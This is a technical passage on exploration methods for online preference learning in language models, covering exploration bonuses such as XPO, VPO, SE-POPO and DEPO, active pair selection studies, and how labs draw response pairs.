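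Their remedy, *exploratory preference optimization* (XPO), needs only a small change to online DPO.

1. Draw one response from the current policy and another, y′, from the reference policy.
2. Have an annotator compare them, and add the result to the data.
3. Choose the policy π that minimizes

α Σ log π(y′ | x) − Σ log σ(β log[π(y⁺ | x)/π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x)/π_ref(y⁻ | x)]).

The first sum is the bonus, and α sets its weight. The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss, where y⁺ is the preferred response in each pair and y⁻ is the other.

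Making reference responses less likely is a form of optimism. Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy gives β log(π/π_ref) = r − V, where V is the best achievable J for the prompt. If the reward of a reference response y′ stays the same, lowering its probability raises V, so the policy acts as though much better responses exist. The DPO loss counteracts this effect where the labels already show which response is better, so the bonus has the most influence where they don't.

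For example, suppose the labels fit two reward functions equally well. Both give every familiar response a reward of 0, but the first gives 0 and the second gives 1 to an untested response with a reference probability of 0.01. At β = 0.1, the policy for the first function is the reference policy. The policy for the second gives the untested response a probability of 0.996 and lowers the average log-probability of reference responses by 5.3. The bonus therefore selects the second policy without the lab having to calculate its uncertainty about the reward, and the loop immediately tests the response. If the response is bad, the new labels rule out the second reward function.

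After T comparisons, the best policy XPO has produced falls short of the optimal J by at most order

(V_max + R) e^(2R) × log T × √(C_cov log(NT/δ)/T),

where N is the number of candidate policies and V_max limits the size of β log(π/π_ref). The *coverability* C_cov measures how well one ideal sampling distribution could cover every candidate policy. It is at most 2 in the two-response problem, so XPO avoids the failure that traps online DPO. But the reward range still enters exponentially. Solving for T gives a factor of e^(4R), which is 55 at R = 1 and about 8 × 10¹³ at R = 8.

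Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, reached nearly the same bonus by another route. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward function that maximizes

log-likelihood of the labels + α J*(r),

where J*(r) is the best J any policy could achieve if r were the true reward. Adding a constant to every reward would raise J* without changing the likelihood, so they require rewards to average zero under a fixed *calibration policy*. In terms of the policy, the bonus again lowers the log-probability of certain responses, this time those of the calibration policy. If that is the reference policy, VPO and XPO have essentially the same bonus, but VPO draws both responses from the current policy.

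The VPO regret bound is of order exp(2C + C/β) √(κdT), for d features, reward weights of length at most C, and a ratio of at most κ between the calibration and reference policies. At C = 1 and β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 163,000, so this result doesn't show that the bonus removes the exponential dependence on 1/β.

In small simulations with ten responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = 1, a well-chosen bonus slightly raised regret over the first 100 iterations and lowered it afterwards. Greedy sampling should do well with regularization this strong. However, the learners took only 20 small optimizer steps per iteration, so the learner without a bonus wasn't sampling from the exact optimal policy, as the greedy theorems require.

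### Bonuses that choose the wrong pairs

Even when a bonus identifies the right uncertainty, the comparisons collected with it may not reduce that uncertainty. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) give an example for each of the two sampling schemes.

The VPO example uses three responses with equal reference probabilities. Response A has a reward of 1, while B and C have rewards of 0. The calibration policy gives A more than half of its probability. Suppose the first pair doesn't include A, which happens four times in nine. The bonus favors reward functions that allow a large improvement over the calibration policy, and the possible improvement is largest if A is terrible and B or C is excellent. No label contradicts this, so the learner almost stops sampling A. It keeps comparing B with C, which provides no information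 about A.

With a probability of at least 0.16, this leaves VPO at least half a point short of the best J until round ½ exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the largest reward the learner considers possible. At r_max/β = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. Without the bonus, a learner that started from equal estimates would have kept sampling A about a third of the time. The example doesn't cover calibration to the reference policy, which gives A a probability of only a third here, so a lab can avoid this particular failure by calibrating that way.

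XPO compares the current policy with the reference, which avoids that problem but can produce one-sided comparisons. The second example has rewards of 0, r_max − 2 and r_max, as in the earlier case with 0, 6 and 8. The reference policy nearly always gives the worst response, so both good responses keep beating it and the learner can't tell them apart. The proven loss is small, however. At r_max = 8, the theorem guarantees a loss of 0.01 per round for at most 1,490 rounds, with a probability of at least 1/64, which gives an expected total of about 0.23.

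### Comparing against a stronger opponent

Chen and colleagues remove the exponential dependence on the reward range by improving the opponent in stages. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, works as follows.

1. Use the reference policy as the first opponent.
2. For T rounds, compare a response from the current policy with one from the opponent, and refit the policy with a bonus after each label.
3. Make a random mixture of the T policies from this stage the new opponent.
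4. Repeat for about R stages.

The inner routine, called POPO, chooses the reward function that maximizes

log-likelihood of the labels + α × (predicted probability that the resulting policy beats the opponent).

A win probability can't exceed 1, so this bonus barely increases when a response that already wins 99.9% of the time looks even better.

The stages work because the policy can make part of its improvement even against a weak opponent. If the best response beats the opponent 99.97% of the time and the policy learns to win 99% of the time, the reward of its responses is already about 4.6 higher than the opponent's. That policy then becomes the opponent, and the next comparisons are more even. Once the reward of the policy's responses is at most 1 higher than the opponent's, the shortfall in reward is at most 20R times the shortfall in win probability, with no exponential factor.

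SE-POPO needs on the order of dR⁷ log N/ε² comparisons to get within ε of the highest plain reward. At R = 8, R⁷ is about 2 million, while the corresponding factor in the XPO bound is 8 × 10¹³. The theorem assumes that win probabilities are linear in known features and β shrinks faster than 1/√T, so the penalty nearly disappears in a long run.

Each round, Li and Yan compare the latest policy with the previous one and measure the bonus relative to the latest policy, so the bonus steers the learner toward uncertainty that its next comparison will reduce. Their regularized regret grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)), an exponent of 0.52 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 1, and depends only polynomially on the reward range and the number of responses. However, the analysis treats a single prompt with a finite list of unrelated responses, and for text, even polynomial dependence on the number of responses makes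 the bound far too large to be useful.

They conjecture that any algorithm must accept a slower rate in T to avoid exponential factors. That seems too pessimistic for small reward ranges, because the 2026 algorithm by Wu and colleagues has logarithmic regret without a factor of e^η when rewards are between 0 and 1. If the conjecture holds, it probably applies to wide reward ranges.

### Estimating uncertainty from past comparisons

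None of these bonuses records which comparisons the lab has already made, except through the fit to the labels. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (May 2026) adds such a record, in a method called DEPO. It represents each response by the average of the model's last-layer activations, compressed to 512 numbers, and each pair by the difference ψ between its two vectors. The uncertainty of a pair is

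b = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + Σ ψψᵀ over past pairs.

This applies the UCB idea to directions instead of individual responses. With λ = 1, a direction of length 1 has an uncertainty of γ before the data cover it and γ/10 after 99 comparisons along it.

DEPO's regret bounds are weaker than they first appear. Its bound on preference regret, which measures lost win probability, still contains a factor exponential in the size of the reward weights. A second bound, for varied comparisons, replaces d√T with √(dT/g), where g is the least variation in any direction. Because the features have length at most 1, g is at most 1/d, so the second bound is never better than the first, ignoring logarithmic factors.

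The practical version also departs from the theory. It adds this term to the DPO objective that the policy maximizes:

α Σ σ(β log[π(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)] + b).

The sum runs over past pairs, whose b values don't depend on the policy. These values affect training only by shifting the point at which σ's slope is evaluated. With the default setting, a typical b is about 0.02, which changes the slope by at most 2%. Unusual pairs have larger b values, but it is hard to see how the uncertainty estimate could account for all of DEPO's gains. As published, the term also raises the probability of the opponent's responses y′, whereas the bonuses in XPO and POPO lower it.

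Randomizing the reward is an alternative to adding a bonus. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) draw reward weights at random from a normal distribution around the current estimate, with a wider spread where there is less data. They train a policy for the sampled reward and compare it with the previous policy. If the learner estimates that option B's reward is 0.5 lower than option A's, with a standard deviation of 1 on the difference, the sampled reward favors B 31% of the time. The learner keeps trying B until the evidence against it is strong.

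This method avoids maximizing an uncertainty bonus over policies, which is computationally intractable in general reinforcement learning. Its regret is of order √(κd³T), up to logarithms, where κ is now the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). At a reward gap of 8, κ is about 3,000, so √κ is about 55. The lab still has to maintain V and do a separate training run for every sampled reward. A second version reduces this work by updating less often and choosing a batch of informative pairs for annotators to label in parallel.

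### What the bonuses gained on language models

The DEPO paper compares four methods after three rounds. It uses the same setup as Chen and colleagues, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, prompts from UltraFeedback, and a reward model as annotator. All values except the effective dimension are percentages. The coding results come from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on preferences for programs that pass more tests.

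| Measure | DPO, no bonus | XPO | POPO | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, held-out prompts, same annotator | 72.5 | 72.9 | 73.2 | 74.1 |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts, same annotator | 91.2 | 91.6 | 92.4 | 92.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2, different judge, adjusted for length | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 | 41.6 |
| Coding problems solved, easy | 57.6 | 58.4 | 58.2 | 62.5 |
| Coding problems solved, medium | 14.5 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 18.8 |
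| Effective dimension of collected pairs, as a share of the maximum | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

Every bonus helped on these measures, but most of the improvement came from the loop. On medium coding problems, three rounds without a bonus raised the success rate from 3.8% to 14.5%, and the best bonus added another 4.3 points. The pairs collected with DPO were also fairly varied already.

On held-out prompts, the advantages of XPO and POPO are about as large as the reported spread between runs, roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are larger, but Chen and colleagues argue that results from a different judge are weak evidence of how well a method learns from its own annotator. In their experiments, DPO, XPO and their algorithm scored almost the same. On nine academic tests, their algorithm did best on four, DPO on three and XPO on two.

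The results for VPO are weaker. Mei and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, on successive parts of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts, with an AI model as annotator. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rates over three iterations were 22.5%, 21.8% and 22.2% for VPO, and 20.5%, 22.1% and 22.2% for DPO. The reported advantage comes from comparing each method's best iteration. On MT-Bench, a chat test scored out of 10, VPO finished at 7.61 and DPO at 7.46. They took the DPO scores from another paper instead of rerunning the baseline. They also trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarize posts. In direct comparisons on that task, VPO did better than online DPO, and its advantage was larger at the higher of two bonus weights.

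### Why greedy sampling can still be efficient

These papers call passive collection inadequate, while Wu and colleagues prove that greedy sampling is efficient. Both can be right because they address different problems. In the table, R is the reward range and β is the KL coefficient.

| Result | Reward range | Penalty | Measure of success | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy theorems | R = 1 | Any, but the bound grows like e^(2/β) | Regularized regret | Grows like a power of log T |
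| XPO, Xie and colleagues | Any, at a cost of e^(2R) | Any | Shortfall in J | Shrinks like 1/√T |
| VPO, Mei and colleagues | Exponential cost | Exponential cost in 1/β | Regularized regret | Grows like √T |
| SE-POPO, Chen and colleagues | Any, at a cost of R⁷ in labels | Must fade as T grows | Plain reward | ε after order 1/ε² labels |
| Moving opponent, Li and Yan | Any, at a polynomial cost | Any | Regularized regret | Grows like T^((β+1)/(β+2)) |

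The greedy theorems assume a reward range of 1, where even the most lopsided comparison carries 79% as much information as an even match. Converting a lab's settings with η = R/β gives the right policy but doesn't change how one-sided the labels are. A loop with R = 1 and β = 0.1 and one with R = 8 and β = 0.8 both have η = 10, but comparisons in the second can carry as little as 1/746 of the maximum information, so closely matched pairs are much more important there.

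The strength of the penalty matters just as much. With R = 1, the lower bound by Xie and colleagues applies only when η is above about 5.5, and it guarantees a failure lasting ½ e^(η/8) rounds. That is less than two rounds at η = 10, about 260 at η = 50 and 134,000 at η = 100. The greedy upper bound grows like e^(2η), so the two results are compatible, but nobody has proved whether greedy sampling does well in the wide range between them.

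SE-POPO is designed to maximize reward alone and uses a vanishing penalty, so any reward lost to a strong penalty counts as a shortfall in its theorem.

The language-model experiments are far outside the range that favors greedy sampling. The DEPO runs used β = 0.03, so η was at least 33 if rewards on a prompt differed by 1 or more. Greedy collection could fail badly at that value, yet DPO without a bonus stayed within about two points of the best method on held-out prompts. The starting model probably already gave good responses to most of these prompts often enough for passive sampling to find them. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about prompts on which good responses are extremely rare, where a bonus should help most in theory.

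### What a bonus costs

XPO's bonus adds one term to the loss and reuses responses the lab already has, so it needs almost no extra generation, but it makes the optimization harder. The objective is non-convex even for simple policies, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to optimize as β falls, which is also when exploration matters most.

More faithful bonuses need more computation. The exact POPO bonus requires fresh responses from the policy during every update. Chen and colleagues found this too slow, so they dropped the part of the bonus that needed fresh responses. They also tried reweighting old responses instead, but this performed very poorly. DEPO uses stored pairs to avoid the slow sampling, but it must extract features for every response and update a 512 × 512 matrix.

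Some labels go to responses that turn out to be weak. VPO's higher regret in its first 100 iterations is one sign of this. Its win rate on the summarization task also fluctuated more at the larger bonus weight. Bonuses that lower the probability of earlier responses can also encourage longer answers. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the average length on AlpacaEval was 2,257 for DPO, 2,346 for XPO and 2,358 for SE-POPO. A lab whose annotators favor long answers could mistake some of the effect of this added length for better exploration.

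The need to tune the bonus weight α may be the largest drawback of an exploration bonus. DEPO won 74.1% of comparisons on held-out prompts at its default weight, but 72.4% at twice that weight and 72.2% at a tenth of it. DPO won 72.5% with no bonus. On AlpacaEval prompts, doubling the weight lowered DEPO's win rate from 92.8% to 89.6%, below DPO's 91.2%. The theoretical values of α depend on quantities that a lab can't measure, such as C_cov, so the lab has to find the weight by trial.

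A lab can judge whether that is worthwhile by expressing the gain in labels. In the DEPO paper's runs, the third round of DPO raised the win rate on held-out prompts by 5.9 points. If a round has 20,000 comparisons, as in the setup by Dong and colleagues, XPO's advantage of 0.4 points is equivalent to about 1,400 labels, POPO's 0.7 to about 2,400, and DEPO's 1.6 to about 5,400. These figures are rough and probably somewhat low, because a fourth round would add less than the third.

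Changing the bonus weight α changes which responses the loop generates, so each value needs its own run. Testing three extra values over three rounds would take 180,000 new labels, far more than the bonus saves in one run. With human annotators, tuning α makes sense only if the lab can do it with an AI judge first or will reuse the same value in many later runs.

A lab with one-sided comparisons should first change the pairs, since this requires no bonus weight. It can draw both responses from recent policies and use only a small share of reference responses. If the reference model almost never produces a good response, better pairing won't help, and the lab should try to improve that model before adding a bonus. A bonus is most justified in a loop with a weak penalty and expensive labels, where good responses are uncommon but the reward model can detect their features.

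## Compare greedy and exploratory collection on language models

The bonuses in the previous section change which responses the model generates. A lab can also explore at the annotation step, by sampling responses greedily and then using their uncertainty to choose which to label. Two studies compare this selection with random choice, with opposing headline results. Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026). In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a model trained offline on 200,000.

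### Active selection in online DPO

Oh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They took 10,000 examples each from Anthropic's harmlessness data, its helpfulness data and UltraFeedback. They gave each model one pass of supervised fine-tuning, then 625 steps of online DPO with the fine-tuned model as the fixed reference. The batch size was 64 and the trainer used every pair four times, which implies about 10,000 labels per run. The labels came from three reward models of varying quality and from the GPT-5 family. The judge that labeled a run also scored its final win rate against the reference.

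The random baseline labels random pairs of the current policy's responses. The active method works in two steps.

1. Estimate the entropy of the policy on each prompt, as the average negative log-probability of several sampled responses, and keep the prompts with the highest values.
2. Among these, label the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref).

The table shows six of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model. Each figure averages three runs.

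| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Benchmark accuracy, random | Benchmark accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 62.3% | 64.3% | +0.6 | −0.6 |
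| UltraFeedback, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| UltraFeedback, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations. In several of them, active selection was clearly worse. With GPT-5 as the judge, active selection left Qwen2.5-7B slightly below its starting point.

A model's win rate can rise even as its responses collapse. When Gemma-2B trained against Beaver, a safety-focused reward model, its average response shrank from 206 characters to none by step 500, while its win rate rose above 70%. Such failures show up in the accuracy columns, which give the average change on standard benchmarks in percentage points. Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help prevent them. On harmlessness, average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in three of 12 combinations with random selection and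 in none with active selection. But on UltraFeedback, it fell that much in three of nine combinations with each method. A single bad run can produce such an average. For Gemma-2B with Beaver, the mean and spread are consistent with one run that lost about 28 points and two that lost almost nothing. Three runs per combination are too few to show that active selection prevents collapse.

Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection, at 181 seconds per cycle of labeling and training compared with 9. The difference matters when an AI judge answers almost instantly. But if a cycle covers 64 pairs, the extra time is under 3 seconds per label, far less than a person needs to read two responses.

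Oh and colleagues attribute the result to strong priors and rich candidate pools. They argue that a pretrained model needs only small adjustments and that its samples already vary enough to make a random pair informative. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not isolate it, because they did not vary the richness of the pool separately. They also acknowledge that they tried only one selection method and no model above 7 billion parameters.

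The selection method itself is a plausible cause, because neither step measures uncertainty about what annotators prefer. A request for a poem has high entropy even if the loop has already learned which poems people like. The entropy formula also sums log-probabilities over the whole response, so it favors prompts with long answers. The second step favors pairs whose implicit rewards already differ strongly. At the start of training it can't rank pairs, because the policy equals the reference and every implicit reward is zero. Since this step considers only two responses per prompt, the method mostly chooses prompts rather than responses, which trains the model on an unrepresentative part of the pool.

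### Labeling the pairs on which reward models disagree

Asghari and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind built on *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which also came from Google DeepMind. The earlier paper found that uncertainty-guided queries greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but its training loop updated only the reward model. The 2026 loop updates the language model as well. It trains a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback simulates the annotator, drawing each choice from the Bradley-Terry model.

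Each cycle has four steps.

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, drawing every token from the five most probable ones.
2. The loop picks one of the 120 possible pairs for each prompt and sends it to the simulated annotator.
3. The 64 choices update the reward model.
4. The reward model's scores update the policy, on these prompts and on 64 new ones that need no labels.

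The uncertainty estimate comes from an *epistemic neural network*, here a reward model with many small output networks on top of one shared language model. One of them gives the ordinary reward estimate. The others form an ensemble of 100 members, each combining a fixed random network with one that learns from the labels. Training brings the members into agreement on comparisons like those in the data, but their predictions spread out on unfamiliar ones because their random networks still differ. The extra networks add less than 5% to the parameter count.

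For each pair of responses, every member z predicts a probability p_z that the first one wins. The loop labels the pair with the largest variance of p_z across members. If all members predict 50%, the variance is zero, and the label would be random and teach the model nothing. If half predict 90% and half 10%, the variance is 0.16, and the label gives evidence about which half is closer to the truth.

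This rule also avoids the one-sided comparisons that hurt some bonuses. Suppose half the members estimate the reward gap as −1 and half as 1. Their predicted win probabilities are 27% and 73%, with a variance of 0.053. If they instead estimate it as 6 and 8, their reward estimates still differ by 2, but both predicted win probabilities are above 99.7%, and the variance is about 47,000 times smaller.

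In one example from the paper, the task is to classify a comment on water intake as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the highest variance is "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would sometimes choose the first pair for labeling.

### The affirmative nudge

Online training of this kind often improves for a while and then deteriorates sharply. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with a small change to the policy update. For an ordered pair of responses (Y, Y′), the update moves the log-probability of Y in proportion to

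p(Y beats Y′) − ½ + ε,

where p comes from the reward model and ε is a small positive number, the *affirmative nudge*. The update also treats the pair in reverse order. If p is 0.7 and ε is 0.02, the better response gets a push of +0.22 and the worse one −0.18. Without the nudge, the pushes would be +0.20 and −0.20.

The nudge is the same for every response, so it is not an exploration bonus. If the responses came from the exact policy, it would cancel out on average, because the gradients of the log-probabilities average to zero. But step 1 samples only from the five most probable tokens, so the nudge probably shifts probability towards those and away from unlikely text. This shift may be what stops the deterioration. Asghari and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate and returning to earlier checkpoints, but both gave worse results than the nudge.

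### Separating exploration from online updating

The exploring loop's tenfold saving is relative to offline training, so it reflects several changes combined. Two intermediate versions in the experiment help separate their effects.

| Version | Model that writes the responses | Policy updates | Pair that the annotator sees | Nudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Starting model | After all labels | Random | No |
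| Periodic | Model from the previous round | Every 25,600 labels | Random | No |
| Online | Current model | Every 64 labels | Random pair of 16 | Yes |
| Information-directed | Current model | Every 64 labels | Most disputed pair of 16 | Yes |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of exploration almost completely. Both versions generate the same number of responses and update the policy in the same way. The exploring version also has a larger output network for its reward estimate, but that network did not improve the other versions. The exploring version did better than the online one, so choosing pairs by uncertainty helped. However, Asghari and colleagues show the win rates only as curves and don't say how many labels exploration alone saves. They call both the gain from online learning and the gain from exploration "enormous". For comparison, they put the savings in earlier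 work on active exploration at a factor of two to five.

Besides changing the source of the responses, the step from offline to online adds the nudge and trains the policy on additional pairs, each made of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring of the 16 responses. Each cycle uses 512 ordered pairs in the policy update, and the annotator has seen only a quarter of them. The separate reward model makes it possible to train on the rest. When Asghari and colleagues updated the policy directly from the labels, as DPO does, it did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with the online version.

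Collecting labels in rounds of 20,000 resembles the periodic version. In this experiment, that version was still in its first round after 20,000 labels, so its annotators were still comparing responses from the starting model. To get the full benefit of online updating, a lab would have to update the models after every 64 labels, or more than 3,000 times for 200,000 labels. This is easy with a simulated annotator, but harder with people who work in shifts and whose labels need quality checks.

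The paper's most striking figure, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve of the form

win rate = 1 − ½ (n/a)^(−b)

to the results of each method, where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. The curves predict that the exploring loop with a million labels would match offline training with a billion. The experiment stopped at 200,000, so the offline prediction extends 5,000 times beyond the data. It is also sensitive to the exponents. For the saving to grow from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, b must be about 2.2 times as large for the exploring loop as for offline training. If it were 1.8 times as large, the saving at a million labels would be about 230-fold.

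### Why the two studies disagree

| | Oh and colleagues | Asghari and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| What learns from the labels | The policy, through DPO | A separate reward model |
| Baseline for the headline result | Online, random pairs | Offline |
| What the method selects | Mostly prompts | Pairs of responses |
| Measure of uncertainty | Entropy of the policy, then implicit reward gap | Disagreement among 100 reward estimates |
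| Labels | About 10,000 | Up to 200,000 |
| Annotator | Reward models and GPT-5 models | Gemini-based reward model |
| Reference for the penalty | Fixed | Moving average of the policy |

Much of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Oh and colleagues compare active selection with a loop that already collects data online, and their design includes no comparison equivalent to the one behind the tenfold saving. Even so, exploration outperformed random pair selection in one study but not in the other.

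Strong priors and rich candidate pools can't fully explain this. Exploration still helped with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which presumably has stronger priors than Gemma-2B, even though the random baseline of Asghari and colleagues also draws on a rich pool of 16 responses from the current policy.

A better explanation, supported by the tests in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, is that reward models and DPO benefit from different pairs. For each UltraFeedback prompt, 30 open-weight models wrote responses, a selection rule picked two, and an AI judge marked the better one. *ActiveUltraFeedback* then used the resulting data to train a reward model and, separately, to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table gives the gains over the starting model in percentage points.

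| Rule for choosing the pair | Fine-tuned model, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two responses that might each be the best | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Best and worst of all 30, according to the judge | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model against a 0.6-billion one | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| One that might be the best, one that might be the worst | 12.7 | 31.2 |
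| Largest plausible gap in quality | 12.0 | 33.9 |

The second rule is close to the one Asghari and colleagues use. It did worse than random choice for DPO and slightly better for reward models, though the 1.9-point difference is just under the 2 points that the researchers treat as significant. The rules that worked for DPO all produce pairs with a large difference in quality. The last two rules gave better fine-tuned models with 5,000 to 10,000 labels than random pairs did with 60,000.

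The loop at Google DeepMind can meet both needs because it collects labels on the most disputed pairs to improve the reward model, then trains the policy partly on the responses that model scores best and worst. DPO trains the policy on the labeled pair itself, so a pair chosen for its uncertainty has to be both informative and good for training the policy.

This account does not fully explain the results of Oh and colleagues, because they also look for large gaps in their second step. But they measure those gaps with the policy's own implicit reward, which is unreliable early in training. Their two responses also come from the same model, whereas those in *ActiveUltraFeedback* came from models of very different quality.

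The DPO results do not show that exploration caused the improvement either. Pairing the judge's best and worst responses, or pairing a large model's response with a small model's, uses no uncertainty estimate and did about as well as the rules that use one. The estimate mainly reduces annotation, since finding the best and worst of 30 responses directly requires judging all 30. The tests also did not include the obvious greedy alternative of pairing the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards, as Dong and colleagues did in 2024.

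Some contrast between responses is best even for a reward model. Although one-sided comparisons carry little information, as shown earlier, widening the difference in a feature also adds information about that feature's weight. The total information peaks at a reward gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. This peak doesn't explain why far more lopsided pairs work in DPO, where training also benefits from a good response to imitate and labels that are almost never wrong.

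The two studies also use different penalties. Oh and colleagues keep the reference policy fixed, while Asghari and colleagues let it follow the policy being trained. Deliberate exploration should matter more with a moving reference, but neither study varied the penalty to test this.

Both studies used simulated annotators. The simulated annotator in the Google DeepMind study exactly follows the Bradley-Terry model, which is also the learner's assumed model, and the same annotator scored the final models. Real annotators disagree for reasons that no single reward captures, and they may disagree most often on the pairs that are hardest for the ensemble to predict. The saving with human labels could therefore be smaller than tenfold, but no public experiment seems to have measured it.

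### How labs draw response pairs

Recent technical reports describe mostly passive exploration. *Ministral 3* (2026), which covers a family of small models from Mistral, describes the simplest version. For each prompt, the current policy generates two responses at a temperature of 0.7, and a pairwise reward model ranks them. The loss weights each response by its estimated chance of winning, and a response stuck in an endless loop automatically loses. Mistral found that this online method aligned the models better with human preferences than training on a fixed set of pairs.

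*Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss AI Initiative, describes a loop that trains on pairs with more contrast. The 8-billion-parameter model writes 12 responses per prompt at a temperature of 1, an AI judge scores them, and DPO trains on the best and the worst. The 70-billion-parameter model writes eight. This is still passive exploration, because the loop chooses pairs by estimated quality, not uncertainty. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter checkpoint, the online loop raised the average benchmark score by 4.4 points, and training on fixed pairs raised it by 3.7. On an instruction-following test, the loop raised the score from 80.2 to 86.1, while the score with fixed pairs was 80.0.

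Scoring every response removes most of the reason to choose pairs by uncertainty. At 12 responses per prompt, one pass over the 242,688 prompts takes about 2.9 million judgements, which is feasible for an AI judge but not for people.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a judge model to compare all pairs of the policy's responses to a prompt, which takes 120 comparisons for 16 responses. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) instead compares each response with one fixed answer from another model, Gemma 4 31B, which would take 16 comparisons for the same number of responses. In both cases, the variety among responses comes from the policy's own sampling. Comparisons with a fixed answer become more one-sided as the policy improves, although the judge's scores on several criteria can still separate two responses that both beat it.

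Other pipelines get variety by using several models. The fixed pairs for the larger Apertus model came from 24 models with between 0.5 and 675 billion parameters. Each pair combined the responses a judge rated best and worst, which differed by 3.8 points on average out of a possible 4. One small model supplied 38% of the rejected responses, so the pairs are less varied than one would expect from 24 models. *Apertus 1.5* cites *ActiveUltraFeedback* as finding this pairing rule the strongest, but three other rules scored higher for DPO in the main comparison in *ActiveUltraFeedback*.

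*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that using better models to write the responses brought no improvement until the contrast within pairs was restored. It combined pairs from a strong and a weak model with pairs that a GPT model had judged. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning tasks, where the 5,000 pairs with the largest differences in reasoning quality worked about as well as all 16,500. *Bathys* (2026), on a search agent, describes mixing the agent's own attempts with pairs that contrast a stronger model's attempts with poor ones. Responses from other models serve as the fixed, varied policy that Lee and colleagues assume, but no one has checked whether they cover every direction that matters. They are not strictly passive exploration, since the variety doesn't come from the policy being trained.

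Temperature is a limited source of variety. In early experiments for *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a lower temperature and stricter token sampling gave less varied rewards and worse final models, so a lab should at least avoid narrowing its samples. But raising the temperature doesn't restore the variety that training removes. In *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026), three samples differed in their measured qualities 45% of the time for the base model, but only 11% of the time after ordinary reinforcement learning with the same sampling settings. Temperatures of up to 1.5 did not bring the best of 30 samples up to the level of a model trained for diversity. A lab that relies on passive exploration may therefore get less of it in later rounds, even with the same sampling settings.

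In most of these pipelines, people label nothing during the loop. The judge model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, was trained on existing collections of human preferences and synthetic safety data, and the online loop queries only that judge. Choosing pairs by uncertainty in such a loop would save computation but no human labels. Meta's production cycle, in which annotators rank new pairs for each successive model, is closer to the setting where exploration could save money.

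There seems to be no public account of how the developers of the leading closed models currently choose which pairs of responses human annotators compare. Google DeepMind's study shows that researchers there have built a preference-collection loop that uses exploration, but it does not show that any released model was trained with one.

A lab with human annotators can test ways of choosing pairs on its own data before changing its collection loop. It can generate 16 responses per prompt as usual, then label a random pair on half of the prompts and the most disputed pair on the other half. It then trains one reward model on each half and compares their accuracy on random pairs from new prompts. If accuracy is near 70%, about 4,200 of these test comparisons are enough for a two-point difference to be two standard errors from zero, and fewer are needed if the two models tend to make the same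 mistakes. The training labels remain useful whichever rule produces the more accurate model.

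## Watch the run and switch when greedy collection stalls

The lab checks the reference model and the prompts before the loop starts, but a greedy loop can still lock in later. The loop's ordinary statistics may not show this, because the lab calculates them only from responses that the loop still samples.

In the earlier example with η = 20, the learner underrates option B, and only one pair in about 11,000 contains both A and B. A test set of 2,000 pairs from the loop will probably contain no such pair, so the reward model can score well on it while still underrating B. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* shows that misleading first samples of the other options are enough for the learner to get stuck, as long as the average reward of the option it keeps choosing then stays near its true value. Averages normally do that, so nothing in the data looks wrong after the unlucky start.

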